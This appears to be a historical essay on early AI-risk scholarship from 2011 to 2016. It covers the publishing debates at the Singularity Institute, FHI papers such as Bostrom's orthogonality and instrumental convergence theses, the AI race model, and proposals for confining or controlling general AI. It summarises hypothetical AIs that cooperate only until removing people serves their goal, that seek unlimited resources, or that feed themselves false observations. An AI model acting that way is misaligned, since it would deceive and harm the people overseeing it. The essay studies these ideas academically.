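They would then have to justify the word "volition". Yudkowsky explained it with an example in which someone wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. The person guesses box A and decides to take it, but the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's sense, the person's volition is to take box B. Philosophers would say that the person desires the diamond as an end and box A only as a means, and they call what someone would want with full information an "informed desire". Philosophers had written a great deal about informed desires, so Muehlhauser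 saw no need for a new term.

His more serious complaint was that Yudkowsky used "extrapolation" for two different processes. In the example of the boxes, better information changes only the means, whereas growing up together could change the ends themselves. A man who wants revenge on his neighbour might stop wanting it after years in a gentler community, even if he had been right about every fact from the start. An AI that corrects someone's mistake about the boxes can check its answer against a desire the person already has. It can't do this when the desires themselves change, because different upbringings would produce different desires and somebody has to decide which upbringing counts. According to Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky agreed that the distinction was useful but said the paper did not go deeply enough into implementation to need it.

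Wei Dai, who had developed his own decision theory on LessWrong, looked up the standard terms after reading Muehlhauser's comments. He quickly found that some of his objections to Yudkowsky's theory were already standard objections to theories of this kind. Muehlhauser said he did not know whether Yudkowsky had overcome them. The unfamiliar vocabulary seems to have hidden existing criticism from people trying to assess the proposal.

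### Yudkowsky's reply and the reasons against journals

Yudkowsky agreed that the 2004 paper needed rewriting, but he did not want to rewrite it for philosophers. He had opened one of the major papers on informed desire, by David Sobel, and given up after a couple of pages. He wrote that the institute's real audience was the general public and competent AGI researchers. Muehlhauser answered that the AGI researchers were reading *IEEE Intelligent Systems* and *Minds and Machines*. Neither had readership figures. Yudkowsky also objected that only he and Carl Shulman could write such papers, and he was busy with a book.

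On 10 April 2011 Muehlhauser published a much shorter post, *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals*. He gave four:

- Work on websites, including Yudkowsky's writing and Bostrom's preprints, seemed to have had more attention and more good effect than work in journals.
- Journal articles take a lot of time, money and expertise.
- Authors have to overcome obstacles such as biased reviewers and journals' dislike of novelty.
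- The institute could more easily influence established academics by collaborating with them, as Shulman was doing.

When a reader asked for a fuller argument, Muehlhauser said he probably wouldn't take the time to write one.

The first reason is weaker than it looks because, as one commenter pointed out, Bostrom's preprints presumably went on to appear in journals. His readers may have found the free copy online and trusted it partly because a journal had accepted it. If so, the institute had good reason to post its papers on its website, but no reason to keep them out of journals.

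Other commenters defended peer review as quality control. One argued that an author who answers detailed criticisms usually ends up with a much better paper. Referees also stop authors from misdescribing their opponents or citing earlier work very selectively, which matters most to readers who don't know the field well enough to notice. On the other side, a commenter linked to figures suggesting that journals took well over a year on average to publish a paper. Another gave the example of Grigori Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture in preprints posted online in 2002 and 2003. The example supports bypassing journals mainly for proofs, because mathematicians could check Perelman's work more conclusively than most readers could check an informal argument about superintelligence.

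One commenter suggested that FHI, rather than the Singularity Institute, write the journal papers. This would have suited FHI, whose staff needed such papers anyway, but it would also have let FHI decide which of the Singularity Institute's ideas reached journals. Nobody in the thread developed the idea. In practice the two institutes sometimes shared the work, as Muehlhauser had recommended. For example, Shulman and Bostrom wrote a commentary together on Chalmers's article.

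### Papers as a place for discussion

Alyssa Vance, who had studied mathematics and wrote regularly about the institute's ideas, reopened the dispute in June 2012 with an essay on LessWrong. She accepted that papers might be worth publishing for prestige or to satisfy funders, but she argued that they are a terrible way to discuss ideas and gave eleven reasons.

The first objection to journals was that they were slow. Ideas build on one another, so slow publication delays both corrections and further work. Academics can take months to write a paper and months more to publish it. By contrast, when Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute on LessWrong, Yudkowsky posted an equally substantial reply in about three weeks.

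Journals also limited access, commonly charging readers outside universities $30 or more for one article, and a serious project might need hundreds. Vance added that even inside universities, most papers have few readers. She also thought academia selects for conformity, because only a small and shrinking number of academics have tenure and the rest can lose their careers by departing from the usual path. Reviewers who know an author's name may favour people at prestigious universities, where few of the institute's researchers had studied or worked.

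Muehlhauser agreed with her main claim. He replied that almost all discussion of Friendly AI took place in conversation, by email and on forums. The day before, he had talked for three hours with Yudkowsky, Anna Salamon and the computer scientist Paul Christiano, and they had covered more material than a 20-page paper could. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) similarly reports that four researchers, including Yudkowsky and Christiano, spent a week in November on one mathematical problem and estimated that their result would amount to one to three papers if they published it.

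Muehlhauser thought papers had other uses. They attracted busy people who would not look at anything without peer review, saved the staff from explaining the basics to each newcomer, and showed that the institute could do serious research. Writing them also forced him to be clearer and to cite related work. He did not list original research as one of these purposes, though he said papers sometimes contained it. By then he no longer agreed with either of his posts from 2011.

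Muehlhauser had an answer to most of Vance's complaints. The institute put its papers on its website as soon as they were ready, so readers did not have to wait for a journal or have access to it. If one journal proved difficult, the authors could try another. They would refuse to spend 30 hours on revisions that did not improve a paper, because their careers did not depend on where it appeared. But authors who avoid demanding journals also give up some of the credibility that he wanted from publication.

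Vance doubted that journals added much. She asked why, if people read the papers on the institute's website, it should not skip the journals and publish clear, well-referenced posts. She thought that anyone who refused to read an argument because it lacked peer review was probably making an excuse and would not have taken the institute seriously anyway. Muehlhauser replied that such posts took more effort than she supposed, and that Yudkowsky in particular found them very difficult to write. Another commenter added that academics prefer to cite journal articles, so an idea published in a journal could spread through the literature without the institute's help.

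### Whether papers recruited anyone

Vance wrote that she could not remember an academic paper ever convincing her of an informal philosophical argument. Muehlhauser told her not to generalise from one example. He was surveying the most important people working to reduce existential risk, and said that many of them had been strongly influenced by Yudkowsky's two chapters in *Global Catastrophic Risks* or by Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*. When Vance asked for names, he named two people who had come to the subject through *Astronomical Waste*: Nick Beckstead, then a philosophy student, and Jason Gaverick Matheny, who later directed a research agency for the American intelligence services. He was still collecting the data and did not have permission to share the rest.

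Two readers of the exchange also credited Bostrom. One said Bostrom's papers had made him much more interested in the field, partly because they had passed peer review but mostly because they were clear, rigorous and self-contained.

This is weak evidence that journals recruited people. Muehlhauser ran an organisation that published papers, and he named two people from an unfinished survey without saying how many he had asked or how many had arrived through blog posts or friends. *Astronomical Waste* was free on Bostrom's website, so Beckstead and Matheny might have read it there even if no journal had accepted it, and its argument is not specific to AI. Yudkowsky's chapters appeared in a book rather than a journal. The examples do show that formal writing on these subjects sometimes changed what people chose to work on, which is more than Vance's own experience had led her to expect.

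Unpublished writing could reach academics too. One commenter had just read a dissertation from Rutgers University, whose philosophy department ranked among the best in the world. The dissertation's three stated inspirations were John Stuart Mill, John Rawls and Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, which the institute had put online in 2001. But another commenter found on Google Scholar that Yudkowsky's two book chapters already had more citations than his popular web tutorial on probability, which was years older.

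### The proposal for a scholarly wiki

A few weeks before Vance's essay, Muehlhauser had suggested an alternative to both papers and blog posts. In *A Scholarly AI Risk Wiki* (2012), he described a website of more than a hundred linked articles for educated general readers. Chosen authors, mostly staff and part-time researchers at the institute, would write the articles and revise them continually in response to experts' comments. The articles would not go through formal peer review. Vance thought the wiki would solve most of the problems she had listed.

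Muehlhauser argued that no single article, even one as long as Chalmers's, could answer everyone's objections. On a wiki, readers who already expected human-level AI could go straight to the page on confining it, while those who doubted it could start with the forecasts. Authors could also combine a few pages into a journal article later. Most pages would contain new material, because most research on AI risk existed only in private documents and in the heads of people such as Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Shulman and Armstrong. This admission weakens his defence of papers, since outsiders can't correct or extend work they can't read.

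He estimated the two-year cost at $462,000, with $48,000 for staff time, $384,000 for outside researchers and writers, and $30,000 for the site. Wei Dai thought the institute should first write down its unpublished ideas in any form, improve the existing LessWrong wiki, and help make AI risk a proper academic discipline, perhaps by holding a conference with a call for papers. Another commenter argued that the institute had no academic credibility to lend a separate conference, and recommended starting a track at an established one. The person who ran FHI's private wiki said it "hasn't been a great success" and doubted that enough people had the time to keep a public one going.

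The institute took up Wei Dai's second suggestion. *AI risk-related improvements to the LW wiki*, posted in November 2012, announced new and expanded articles on the LessWrong wiki in preparation for the more ambitious scholarly wiki. The Singularity Institute newsletter reported over 120 updated pages. Volunteers then filled some remaining gaps, including an entry on Ring and Orseau's delusion box. The scholarly wiki did not follow. Years later, a reader of the original proposal asked why nobody had built it, and complained that research on the subject was still scattered and hard for newcomers to navigate.

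## Future of Humanity Institute papers in philosophy journals and collections, 2011 to 2016

FHI's researchers were less free than the Singularity Institute's to dismiss journals as not worth the effort. Between 2011 and 2016 they published on AI in philosophy journals, a policy journal and several edited volumes. Some of these papers seem to have gone through ordinary journal submission, while others appeared because an editor or conference organiser had already set aside space for the subject.

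### Where the papers appeared

Five articles appeared outside any themed issue, as far as their published details show, which suggests ordinary submission but doesn't rule out an invitation:

- *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, in *Minds and Machines*, considers how people might confine and use an AI that only answers questions.
- *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), by Bostrom, in *Global Policy*, brought the argument of *Astronomical Waste* to readers interested in government. AI is only one of the risks it covers.
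- An article by Armstrong in *Analysis and Metaphysics* (2013) defends Bostrom's orthogonality thesis at greater length than Bostrom did.
- *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014), by Luke Muehlhauser and Bostrom, is a seven-page piece in *Think*, a philosophy journal for general readers.
- *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) began as an FHI technical report. The journal version, *Racing to the precipice* (2016), takes up six pages of *AI & Society*.

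The remaining papers came through conferences or commissioned books:

- *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) appeared in a themed issue of *Minds and Machines*.
- The conference volume *Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence* (2013) has a chapter by Armstrong on question-answering AI and one by Sandberg on brain emulation.
- Armstrong and Kaj Sotala published a study of AI predictions in the proceedings of a 2012 conference in Pilsen.
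- Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote a chapter on the ethics of AI for *The Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence* (2014).
- Vincent Müller and Bostrom published a poll of experts in a second conference volume, *Fundamental Issues of Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

*Minds and Machines*, a journal on the philosophy of AI and of cognitive science, was the closest FHI had to a natural outlet. Its readers already debated whether machines could think, so an author did not have to justify writing about artificial minds. The journal published two FHI papers on AI risk in 2012 but never covered the subject regularly.

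### Müller's conferences

Müller, a philosopher, organised the first Philosophy and Theory of AI conference in Thessaloniki in October 2011 and the second in Oxford in September 2013. He invited Bostrom to speak at the first and then edited the two publications that came out of it, a themed issue of *Minds and Machines* and a volume of conference papers.

The audience was unlike the one at the AGI conferences. Hubert Dreyfus, who had criticised AI research since the 1960s, also spoke in Thessaloniki, and his paper in the same issue as Bostrom's makes a case against taking superintelligence seriously. Dreyfus argued that researchers repeatedly mistake an early success for the first step on a continuous path to human-level intelligence. He compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree had made progress towards landing on the moon.

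Müller was also a colleague of the people he published. By 2014 he held posts at both FHI and Anatolia College in Thessaloniki, according to the byline of *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, the editorial he wrote after helping to run FHI's own conference. The people he and Bostrom polled included some who had attended the Thessaloniki meeting.

The papers were still open to criticism. Bostrom thanked three anonymous referees for comments on *The Superintelligent Will*, along with nine people by name. Three of the nine were FHI research fellows, and a fourth, Muehlhauser, ran the Singularity Institute. The main risk in relying on the philosophy conferences was that FHI would lose a regular outlet if Müller stopped organising them.

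### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom had suggested in 2003 that a superintelligence might have motives quite unlike human ones. In *The Superintelligent Will* he developed this into a thesis: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. He meant that an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it was.

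Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean roughly instrumental rationality, or skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He argued that an agent can use this skill to pursue any goal. A chess program, for example, searches for moves that score well. If a programmer reverses the sign of the score, the program will search just as well as before but find the moves most likely to lose.

He allowed some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also pointed out that the thesis is about what is logically possible, so it does not imply that engineers could easily give a superintelligence whatever goal they chose.

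Like Yudkowsky in 2008, Bostrom blamed the opposite expectation on the narrow range of minds people have met. Even an alien would have evolved, so it might care about food, injury or offspring, but an AI's only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on Boracay.

### Whether reason constrains goals

The thesis seems to conflict with the Kantian view that a fully rational being would also be fully moral, which Chalmers had not ruled out. Hume's rival view, that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire, would support the thesis, but Bostrom did not want to depend on it. Even if some beliefs, such as the belief that cruelty is wrong, can motivate by themselves, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or it might become highly intelligent without ever forming such beliefs. It might even be built so strangely that nothing in it corresponds to a human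 belief or desire.

Bostrom's main reply to the Kantian was to distinguish intelligence from rationality in the fuller sense. He used Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures except those that will occur on a Tuesday, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom took no position on that, because the man could still be excellent at planning and therefore highly intelligent. He argued similarly that even if there are moral facts that motivate everyone who fully understands them, a brilliant planner might lack the faculty needed to understand them.

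In the journal issue that Müller edited in 2014, András Kornai made a Kantian argument about artificial agents. He drew on the philosopher Alan Gewirth, who argued that because anyone who acts for a purpose needs freedom and a minimum of well-being, they must claim a right to these things and, to be consistent, grant the same right to every other agent. According to Müller's summary, Kornai concluded that a sufficiently rational and autonomous machine will necessarily come to understand what is moral.

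The difficult step is from needing something to claiming a right to it. A machine that makes paperclips has reason to want freedom, but it can want freedom without thinking that anyone owes it that freedom. Bostrom could accept Kornai's conclusion as Müller stated it, since a machine might understand morality without caring about it.

Bostrom's narrow definition of intelligence made the orthogonality thesis more secure but less informative about the machines people worry about. Müller and Michael Cannon later made this point in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality: Can We Have It Both Ways?* (2021). They argued that the usual case for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that AI will surpass people and escape their control assumes general intelligence of the human kind, which includes the ability to reflect on one's goals, while the orthogonality thesis assumes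 only instrumental intelligence. They thought the argument is invalid if the word changes meaning between the premises, and that at least one premise is false if it doesn't.

A defender can answer that a machine doesn't need every human capacity to be dangerous, because skill at planning across many fields, including science and persuasion, would be enough to give it power over people. Reflection also need not change the machine's goal, since it may ask whether to keep making paperclips and judge the answer by the number of paperclips. Müller and Cannon could reply that people who reflect do sometimes abandon their goals, and that nobody has shown that such broad planning skill can exist without the ability to do so. The thesis is still defensible as a claim about possible minds, but it doesn't show which abilities will occur together in real ones.

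### From possible goals to likely behaviour

Bostrom saw three ways to predict what an AI would do, even if it could have almost any goal. People might know which goal its designers had successfully given it. If the AI was a copy of a human brain, they could expect it to inherit that person's motives. Otherwise, they could look for intermediate aims that serve nearly any goal, using his instrumental convergence thesis, which reworked Omohundro's idea of AI drives.

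He made several changes. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and most people file tax returns without one. He gave less weight to inconsistency than Omohundro had, because an agent that never expects to meet a clever bookmaker, or that refuses all bets, loses little by leaving some of its beliefs inconsistent. He also noted that people sometimes knowingly change what they value, as when someone who doesn't care for children decides to have one, expecting to love it.

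Bostrom made a stronger claim about resources, arguing that even a goal as modest as making exactly 32 paperclips might have no natural stopping point. After making them, the agent could still be slightly unsure that it had counted correctly, so it would check again, and then check the equipment it used for checking. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if the agent loses nothing by acquiring more resources and has nothing better to do, it has reason to continue. He added that competition with equally powerful agents would complicate this argument in ways nobody yet understood.

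He concluded that good behaviour could be temporary. An AI whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi might cooperate with people only until getting rid of them would let it calculate more.

### *Racing to the Precipice*

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman studied the people who build AI rather than the AI itself. They assumed that AI could cause a disaster and that precautions slow its development, and asked how much safety competing teams would give up to finish first.

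The model has five quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *n* | The number of teams |
| *c* | A team's capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ |
| µ | How much capability matters compared with taking risks |
| *s* | The safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety) |
| *e* | Enmity: how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster) |

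The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each of the others, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

Suppose that two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, with µ = 2 and *e* = 1. Both start at total safety. If one team cuts its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises by 0.1/µ, or 0.05, which raises its expected payoff by about 0.05. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds a 10 per cent risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.05. The two effects cancel, so neither team cuts its safety.

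With five teams the gain is still 0.05, but a team would have won only a fifth of the time, so the loss falls to 0.02 and every team now cuts safety. The general solution is *s* = µ/(*en*), or 1 if 1 is smaller, which here gives a safety level of 0.4 and a 60 per cent risk of disaster.

Information matters because a team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks. If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. In the two-team example, a team with capability 0.5 would choose a safety level of 0.25.

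If every team's capability is public, the leader sets its safety level at Δ/*e*, again up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. With *e* = 0.5 and a lead of 0.3, for example, it chooses 0.6. The second team could catch up only by cutting its own safety to 0.3, which would give it an expected value of 0.3. It gets the same value by letting the leader win, because the leader has a 60 per cent chance of success and a rival's success is worth half as much to the second team as its own, so it gains nothing by cutting further.

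The formulas give these risks of disaster when µ = 2:

| Teams | Enmity | No information | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Armstrong and colleagues called it surprising that ignorance is never worse than knowledge in this model. Bostrom had earlier used the term "information hazards" for such cases, in which true information does harm. The other comparisons can go either way. If µ falls to 1 for two teams with an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 56 per cent when each knows only its own capability but 42 per cent when everything is public. If µ rises to 5 and teams know only their own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to about 1 per cent. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and a weak team is less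 likely to win against four rivals than against one.

Armstrong and colleagues recommended merging teams, building trust and agreeing on common aims. They were more cautious about recommending secrecy, because teams that hide their progress may find it harder to trust each other.

The percentages depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. The model assumes that a team always gains speed by giving up safety, that every team knows how much danger this creates, and that all teams dislike each other equally. If customers refused to buy unreliable systems, careful work could help a team win, which would change the race considerably. The no-information case also assumes that teams don't know their own strength. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. The assumption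 would become less realistic as organisations learned how hard the problem was.

### *Singularity Hypotheses*

The largest philosophical collection of the period was *Singularity Hypotheses*, edited by Amnon Eden, James Moor, Johnny Søraker and Eric Steinhart and published by Springer. It was not an FHI collection, and FHI's researchers did not write for it. It has a 2012 copyright date but went on sale in April 2013. The editors wrote that many people doubted the rigour of forecasts about the singularity, so they had invited scientists, philosophers, economists and others to assess the forecasts. The collection also had some peer review, which Muehlhauser mentioned in *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, ‘Intelligence Explosion’*, where he asked LessWrong readers for comments on his chapter.

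The book's most unusual feature was the criticism printed directly after its chapters. Steinhart's contents list for *The Singularity Hypothesis* has 21 responses to 17 of the 19 chapters that follow the introduction, but no replies from the chapters' authors. Chalmers had been able to answer 26 commentaries in his symposium, whereas most exchanges in the book ended after one response.

Singularity Institute staff wrote three chapters. Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon reviewed the evidence that people may build human-level AI this century, that an intelligence explosion may follow, and that the result could be disastrous if nobody controls it. They also answered McDermott's objection to Chalmers. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) imagined an extremely powerful genie that carries out a moral theory to the letter. Told to maximise pleasure, it might replace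 people with whatever arrangement of matter feels the most pleasure per gram. They argued from research in psychology and neuroeconomics that people's values are too complicated and too poorly understood to write down. They recommended theories that define the good as what people would want under ideal conditions. Their recommendation was close to Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, but they used the philosophers' vocabulary that Muehlhauser had urged him to use.

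The third, *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2012), repeats much of his 2008 chapter. It retells the story of a neural network that seemed to recognise camouflaged tanks in photographs but had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. Yudkowsky admitted in a note that the story might be apocryphal and that he could find no first-hand report.

The philosopher Colin Allen, who had co-written a book on machine ethics, was unimpressed. He wrote that he had first heard the tank story over 25 years earlier, and compared Yudkowsky's general warnings to a stockbroker's advice to buy low and sell high. He also complained that the chapter cited nothing more recent than 2004, although several people had since proposed specific designs for well-behaved machines. His most useful objection was that Yudkowsky asked readers to jump ahead to a time when AI is already superhuman, which gave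 them no way to distinguish AIs that were engineered differently and so may fail in different ways. A superhuman AI that reasons from explicit rules may fail differently from one that learns from the bottom up, and one descended from self-driving cars may be dangerous in different ways from one descended from military robots.

Yudkowsky was equally blunt in replying to Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti, who had argued that recent research on brains and AI pointed to a slowdown. He said that evolution took far less time to get from early hominids to modern humans than from the first brains to early hominids, which is not what one would expect from diminishing returns. He accused sceptics of inventing plausible curves that did not fit history. The comparison counts against a simple curve of diminishing returns, but evolution didn't redesign its own methods as an AI might, and Yudkowsky offered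 no fitted model.

In his response to Muehlhauser and Salamon, Robin Hanson questioned their aim as well as their evidence. He described their fear of AI as a fear of descendants with different values, and called the attempt to fix those values in advance "value totalitarianism", though he conceded it deserved consideration. A reader reposted the response years later as *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”* because people sent to the chapter's web page did not realise they had to scroll down to find it.

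Some of the sceptical chapters were harsher. In *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, an abstract for their chapter, Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011) argued that believers in the Singularity had neither rational argument nor empirical evidence and relied on faith, as some religious thinkers openly do. They doubted that these believers should be taken seriously.

In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), Theodore Modis argued that growth which looks exponential always turns out to be the early part of an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. On the standard S-curve, a quantity that has reached a tenth of its ceiling is already growing 10 per cent more slowly, relative to its size, than at the start. If the trend visibly bends at that point, it has only about a tenfold increase left. The argument is strong against anyone who extends one trend forever, as Modis accused Kurzweil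 of doing, but weaker against Good's argument, which requires growth to continue only until machines are far beyond people.

Müller thought that discussions of the singularity encouraged "amateurism and vitriolic exchanges", and gave the comments in *Singularity Hypotheses* as an example. The publisher's page quotes readers who liked the comments, including the philosopher Patrick Lin, who said they kept the discussion honest, but publishers choose which praise to print. *Minds and Machines* published Nazaretyan's (2014) four-page review of the book.

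### What philosophy referees could check

A referee trained in philosophy could test Bostrom's thesis thoroughly without a computer. The main questions were whether "intelligence" kept the same meaning throughout, whether Bostrom relied on Hume without saying so, and whether Parfit's Tuesday example supported the distinction Bostrom drew from it.

But the same paper also makes claims that nobody could check at the time. Bostrom wrote that it would probably be technically easier to build a superintelligence that cares only about the digits of pi than one that values human welfare. Whether he was right depends on how engineers will build such a system, which nobody knew in 2012. Similarly, a referee with some mathematics could confirm every formula in the race model without learning whether µ is nearer 1 or 5, though the risk depends heavily on it.

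Referees from computer science could have asked how a proposal related to existing learning methods, as Allen did, but they would not have solved the whole problem, since they had no superintelligence to examine either. In *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, Müller wondered whether rigorous work was possible yet, given how little anyone knew about such systems, and warned that the results could look more like theology than science or analytic philosophy. He also noted that most authors assumed superintelligence would be an agent with goals, when it might have none.

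Müller and Bostrom tried to fill part of this gap by polling experts on when machines would surpass people in nearly every respect. The combined answers gave a probability above 50 per cent that this would happen by 2050. A poll records only what experts believe, however, and when Müller reported the result, he referred readers to a study by Armstrong and two co-authors on whether such estimates should be trusted at all.

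## The Oxford conference on AGI risks and its journal issue, 2012 to 2014

Müller's doubts about rigour arose from an attempt to put AI risk writing through ordinary academic selection. The conference on the Impacts and Risks of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI-Impacts) met at St Anne's College, Oxford, on 10 and 11 December 2012, directly after AGI-12. It led to a 2014 issue of the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*.

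### The conference and the prize

Bostrom and Müller organised the academic side for FHI, with help from Stuart Armstrong, Toby Ord and Anders Sandberg, while Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh ran the practical side. About 150 people attended AGI-12, and according to Müller's editorial, *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, the vast majority also went to AGI-Impacts. He credited the AGI researchers with proposing the joint event. Their attendance at AGI-Impacts shows some interest in the risks, though admission was free for them and they were already in Oxford.

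The organisers asked for papers on how to predict the effects of superintelligent machines, which lines of research to avoid, and how to control an AGI with methods engineers could implement. They also asked how to ensure rigour in what PhilEvents' *Impacts and Risks of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI IMPACTS 2012)* calls a "non-experimental academic field". The keynote speakers were Steve Omohundro and the security expert Bruce Schneier. Schneier argued that security should become a wider discipline concerned with how societies maintain trust.

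The Singularity Institute offered $1,000 for the best paper on how to develop safe designs or goals for AGI presented at either conference. It named the award the Turing Prize to mark the centenary of Alan Turing's birth. Bill Hibbard won with *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, which he had presented at AGI-12, the conference for researchers building AGI. The Singularity Institute also announced in its newsletter that Hibbard had become one of its research associates. Hobson (2012), in *Bill Hibbard Awarded Turing Prize*, quotes him comparing his work to the study of climate change. Hibbard said he was studying the unintended consequences of AI rather than trying to create it, which he expected a large organisation such as IBM or Google to do.

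### From 39 submissions to nine papers

The call for papers on PhilEvents was for abstracts of 400 to 800 words, due by the end of August 2012, so the reviewers probably judged outlines rather than finished papers when they accepted 11 of the 39 submissions. The journal issue included eight of those 11, along with Omohundro's keynote. Müller's further review included a plagiarism software check, which he found useful for catching careless references and authors who reused their own text. He dropped "impacts" from the title because most of the submissions were about risks rather than impacts in general.

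People who had helped run the conference wrote or co-wrote two of the nine papers. Sandberg wrote one, and Armstrong and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote the other with Kaj Sotala. Double-blind review gives some protection against favouritism, but in such a small field a reviewer could often have guessed who wrote a paper.

The organisers had promised a journal issue in 2013, but it came out in July 2014, about nineteen months after the conference. Review accounts for little of the delay. The journal received *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), by Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, on 28 March 2013 and accepted it four weeks later, but did not put it online until 25 April 2014.

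Armstrong explained in *AI prediction case study 1* that he and his co-authors had wanted comments from LessWrong readers before submitting the paper, but that tight deadlines had prevented this. He posted the material there afterwards instead. When he announced the published article on LessWrong, one reader had access through work but could not share the copy because the employer's name was on every page. FHI then put a free version on its website. Muehlhauser had recommended much the same arrangement in 2012.

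### Proposals for safer machines

Most of the issue is about how to make a general AI behave well. Omohundro restated his argument that a chess-playing machine could turn dangerous. He proposed a "Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy", in which engineers would first build limited systems they could prove safe, then use them to help develop more powerful ones.

András Kornai also relied on proof in *Bounding the impact of AGI*. According to a LessWrong summary of the paper, he reasoned that engineers in other fields already have methods for deciding how small a chance of disaster is acceptable. For a disaster that could end humanity, the acceptable chance is so small that no amount of testing could establish it, which leaves mathematical proof. The proof would be long, so several people could practically check it only with theorem-proving software. Even a correct proof would cover only the property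 specified, and a machine could satisfy a badly chosen property while doing harm. Kornai also argued that a sufficiently rational machine must come to understand morality, which was meant to supply part of what such a proof would need.

Three papers took up problems that Ring, Orseau and Dewey had raised at the AGI conferences. Roman Yampolskiy asked how to stop a machine from satisfying its utility function through a useless shortcut, such as feeding itself false observations. Ben Goertzel described a design called GOLEM that he thought might keep its original benevolent goals while it learned and improved itself. Alexey Potapov and Sergey Rodionov proposed a version of AIXI that learns values from more "mature" systems instead of pursuing a fixed reward. This avoids having to write the values down, but someone still has to choose which systems count as mature.

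Ted Goertzel argued that AI had progressed mainly through narrow systems, but that further progress over the next decade, and more likely the next 25 years, would depend increasingly on research into general intelligence. Sandberg asked what people would owe to a brain emulation. If researchers copied a laboratory animal's brain into a computer to spare live animals from an experiment, the copy might also be able to suffer, and the experiment could harm it.

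### How to judge a prediction about AI

Armstrong and colleagues counted any falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction, which let them examine philosophical arguments as well as forecasts with dates. They sorted predictions into four types:

- Timelines and outcomes give a date for a milestone, such as a machine passing the Turing test by 2000.
- Scenarios state what will follow if some condition is met.
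- Plans state that people who take a certain approach will succeed.
- Issues and metastatements describe a problem with some or all approaches to AI, or make a claim about the whole field.

They then asked what supports each prediction. Some predictions rest on a causal model, which explains why something will happen, and some on a non-causal model, which only extends a trend. Some take the "outside view", which treats the case as one of a group of similar cases. Others rest on philosophical argument, expert judgement or the judgement of people without relevant expertise.

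For models that extend a trend, the paper proposes a "counterfactual resiliency check", in which the assessor asks whether the model would still have worked if history had gone slightly differently. Robin Hanson had used the dates of earlier revolutions, such as farming and industry, to estimate when the next one would come. But a different climate or a shortage of coal in Europe could have moved those dates by centuries, so the pattern may be due in large part to chance. Moore's law, the steady exponential growth in the number of components on a chip, holds up better under this check, because it is hard to imagine a technological civilisation of the past fifty years in which computing did not grow in roughly this way.

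Armstrong and colleagues expected experts to be poor at predicting when AI would arrive. Research on expertise shows that people judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. Nobody had built a human-level AI, so no forecaster had received that kind of feedback.

They applied these methods to five famous cases:

| Case | Main support | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
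| Proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a field | Expert judgement | Reasonable when written, but very wrong |
| Hubert Dreyfus's attack on AI research, 1965 | Philosophical argument and the record of past disappointments | Right about many difficulties, but too sure that progress was near its limit |
| John Searle's Chinese room, 1980 | Philosophical argument | Two of the three predictions drawn from it correct; the third too early to judge |
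| Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, 1999 | Trends in computing and expert judgement | A good record, but a very inaccurate assessment of it by Kurzweil |
| Omohundro's AI drives, 2008 | Philosophical argument and expert judgement | Sound as a warning of what could happen, unproven as a claim about what would |

The first two cases suggest that it is hard to pick reliable forecasters in advance. The Dartmouth organisers were leading experts, had a detailed plan and did not sound especially boastful. They thought ten people could make significant progress in a summer on problems such as the use of language, and they were wrong by decades. Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in AI, ridiculed AI researchers, but he foresaw that computers would struggle with ambiguity and context, and gave good reasons.

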